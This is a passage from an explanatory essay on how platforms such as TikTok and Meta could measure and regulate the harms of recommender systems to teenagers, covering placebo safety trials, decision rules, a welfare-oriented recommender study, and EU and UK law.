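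One of them was a 16-year-old who died by suicide in February 2022. An internal review found that he had viewed more than 7,500 videos in his last two weeks, and that 73% had themes of sadness or personal struggles. His death alone can't show whether the safeguard would have saved him, but if the company had measured distress, a comparison of millions of people could have shown whether the safeguard reduced it.

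New York's lawsuit against TikTok describes a second kind of experiment. *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges* (Novak Jones, 2026) reports the state's claim that thousands of users who turned on a tool for resetting their recommendations received a version that did nothing. The state alleges that TikTok then compared the groups' time on the site and the effect on advertising revenue. TikTok has broadly denied the allegations and says that, like most companies, it regularly tests new features.

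A placebo can be scientifically useful because people may feel better merely from believing they have reset their feed, but that doesn't justify misleading a teenager who has asked for protection. A company could get consent first, or introduce the safeguard to everyone in a random order and use the people still waiting as the comparison group for a few weeks. It could also exclude those at obvious risk and let an outside committee stop the trial early. These precautions limit what the trial can show, since a short wait can't reveal slow effects and the people excluded may be the ones who would benefit most.

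### One score, several limits or a published list

A trial that measures sleep, symptoms and engagement can produce conflicting results, so the company also needs a rule for combining them. One option is a weighted score, such as the percentage change in watch time minus twice the minutes of sleep lost. An update that raises watch time by 15% and reduces teenagers' sleep by six minutes scores 15 − 12 = +3, so the company launches it. If the weight on sleep is three instead of two, the score is 15 − 18 = −3, and the company doesn't launch it. Whoever sets the weight can decide the outcome, and a large enough gain in watch time can offset any loss of sleep.

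Separate limits prevent that trade. If the limit is five minutes of lost sleep, the update fails however much watch time it adds. But a company can still split one harmful change into many small ones. Ten updates that each reduce sleep by two minutes could all pass, and together they would reduce it by 20. The company could measure the total by keeping a holdout group on the original system throughout and including that group in its sleep surveys.

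A platform could also get around a limit by repeating a trial until it passes. An update whose true loss is exactly five minutes has a 2.5% chance of passing one non-inferiority test by luck, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of 20. Registering every trial in advance would expose the failed trials.

A company could instead publish a set of indicators and let others judge. This makes trade-offs visible, but it doesn't commit the company to stopping a launch over any particular result, and the company can publicise whichever indicator looks best. If it tests 20 unrelated indicators at the 5% level (two-sided) and nothing has really changed, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a significant improvement. The company may also neglect harms that aren't on the list.

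Limits are the best of these for deciding whether to launch a change, provided the company also publishes the full set of indicators, including those it didn't use in the decision. A weighted score is more useful inside the ranking formula, where the system has to put items in order.

Outside testers can make their tests harder to game by keeping part of their method secret. European Commission officials investigating TikTok refused to reveal their specific testing methods for this reason, according to *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026). Secrecy also makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in the tests, although TikTok has the right to examine the evidence against it.

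### Recommending nothing when the benefit is uncertain

The methods so far test a system after somebody has built it. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, propose a safeguard for the moment of recommendation, in which the system stays silent if it can't tell whether a suggestion would help. Their subject is outings such as restaurants and museums, where a bad suggestion costs the user a journey. They define net utility, U, as the enjoyment of the outing minus the cost of getting there, and offer two rules:

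- **Positive Utility Probability** allows a recommendation only if the chance that U is at least zero reaches a threshold, α. A café with a 70% chance of being worth the trip passes at α = 0.6 and fails at 0.8.
- **Regret Minimization** allows it only if the expected regret, meaning the value of the user's best option minus the value of the recommended one, is no more than a limit, ε. A café worth 3 has a regret of 2 if the user could have gone to one worth 5, so it can pass the first rule and fail this one.

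If no option passes, the user chooses without help. Uğurel and Yabe tested the rules on 250 simulated travellers over 60 days. The "oracle" in the table is a hypothetical recommender with access to everyone's true preferences.

| Policy | Recommendations withheld | Average net utility | Trips with a net loss | Users worse off than without the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 100% | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
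| Standard recommender | 33.2% | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Positive Utility Probability, α = 0.6 | 62.0% | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret Minimization | 45.4% | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Oracle | 40.9% | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

The regret rule cut the share of users made worse off by about a fifth. (The paper's discussion gives the reduction as roughly 30%, which doesn't match its table.) Stricter rules weren't always safer. At α = 0.9 the system withheld everything, so people chose their own trips, and 41.5% of those trips had a net loss.

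The idea suits late-night viewing, where the alternative to another video is often sleep. But the simulated travellers reported how satisfied they were after each outing, and the system used their answers to learn how much travel reduced their satisfaction. A teenager who likes a video at 1 a.m. feels the lost sleep the next morning, when the app receives no such report. A platform would need sleep data or surveys to set the threshold, and then a trial to find out whether withholding videos helped.

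### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act places its heaviest duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess every year how their services, including their recommender systems, could harm minors or people's physical and mental well-being. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Under Article 40, regulators can demand data, and since October 2025 approved researchers have been able to apply for internal data to study the risks and the measures against them.

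The word "effective" implies a result, but the Act doesn't specify how a company must measure it and doesn't require a control group. The UK's Online Safety Act requires less evidence of outcomes.

| Rule | What it asks of companies | Does it require evidence of outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 34 | A yearly risk assessment | No set measure, but ignoring relevant data can be a breach |
| EU, Article 35 | Effective safeguards | In principle, but with no prescribed test |
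| EU, Article 40 | Data for regulators and approved researchers | No, though it lets outsiders produce such evidence |
| UK, Online Safety Act | Risk assessments and proportionate safety measures | Mostly no |

The British regulator, Ofcom, publishes codes of practice, and the law treats a company that follows the recommended measures as having met the corresponding duty. A company can therefore comply without showing that fewer children came to harm. The duties also mainly concern illegal or harmful content, so they are poorly suited to protecting a teenager who stays up watching harmless comedy clips. In 2025 Parliament gave ministers the power to require companies to share data with researchers.

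The European Commission has reviewed some companies' assessments in detail. In February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok had disregarded how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). It also judged TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and suggested screen breaks, including at night. Night-time use is a behavioural measure, and it is reasonable to use it as a warning sign, as the Commission does here.

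The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) describes similar findings against Meta in July. In November, the Commission turned to TikTok's recommender system. Its investigators examined about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, deliberately choosing ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Martin reports that they concluded such videos can become damaging through repetition, and that TikTok's remedies don't work. For example, refreshing the feed helped only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while.

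The investigators tested what the safeguard did to the feed, which goes beyond checking that it exists. But this is only evidence about exposure, and linking that exposure to users' mental health required internal documents, other research and expert judgement. A trial that measured mood would provide stronger evidence.

All these findings are preliminary, and TikTok disputes those against it. Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson calling the February findings "categorically false and entirely meritless". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the company called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the legal basis for the case against Meta is contestable. If the Commission confirms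 a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission also wants TikTok to rely on what users say they want instead of how long they watch. That would help people trying to escape a topic, but not those who ask for videos that harm them. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act would ban platforms from recommending content to children on engagement signals alone. Depending on the final wording, a company might comply by adding a prediction of users' survey answers to its ranking formula and giving it a tiny weight. The proposal still needs the support of the European Parliament and member states (Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*).

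Access to data is also in dispute. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches* notes that the Commission adopted preliminary findings in October 2025 about researchers' access to TikTok's public data. Even with full access to internal records, researchers would not learn how long users slept, so they would still have to ask them.

### Objections

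Small companies could fairly object to the cost of such a trial, but a large company could afford it. Paying each of the 30,000 teenagers in the sleep trial $50 would cost $1.5 million, before staff and sleep trackers, which is very little for a company of Meta's size. Even a large company couldn't run a trial of this size for every small update, so it would have to reserve these trials for major changes and test smaller changes together through a long-term holdout. Small companies could share the cost of a study or adopt safeguards that larger trials have already supported.

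Privacy is a more serious concern, because few parents would want a video company to have records of their child's sleep. The company can avoid collecting them by telling a university team which coded accounts have the night break. The team can then collect the diaries and publish only group totals. Requiring parental consent protects children but makes the sample less typical, since the families who agree may be the ones who already enforce a bedtime.

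Companies can also argue that sleep and mood depend on school, family and much else. Random assignment deals with this because those influences affect both groups equally, on average. Very rare harms are still hard to detect. If an outcome affects one user in 10,000 during a trial and a safeguard halves the rate, the company would need outcome data on about 470,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For suicide, waiting for that evidence would also be indefensible. A company can test whether a safeguard reduces exposure or distress and adopt it as a precaution, but it shouldn't claim to have prevented deaths.

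The hardest objection to answer is that companies have good reasons not to measure harm. Meta's surveys of bad experiences became exhibits in court, whereas a company that never runs such surveys has no results to disclose. Voluntary measurement therefore puts companies that measure harm at a disadvantage. The Commission's February finding reduces that disadvantage if it stands, because TikTok's alleged breach includes failing to consider data on minors' night-time use. Regulators could go further by requiring companies to run the trials and publish the results, so that a missing result counts against a company as much as a bad one. Otherwise, the outcry over TikTok's control group may persuade companies to stop keeping control groups, when it would be better to get consent and measure the harm.
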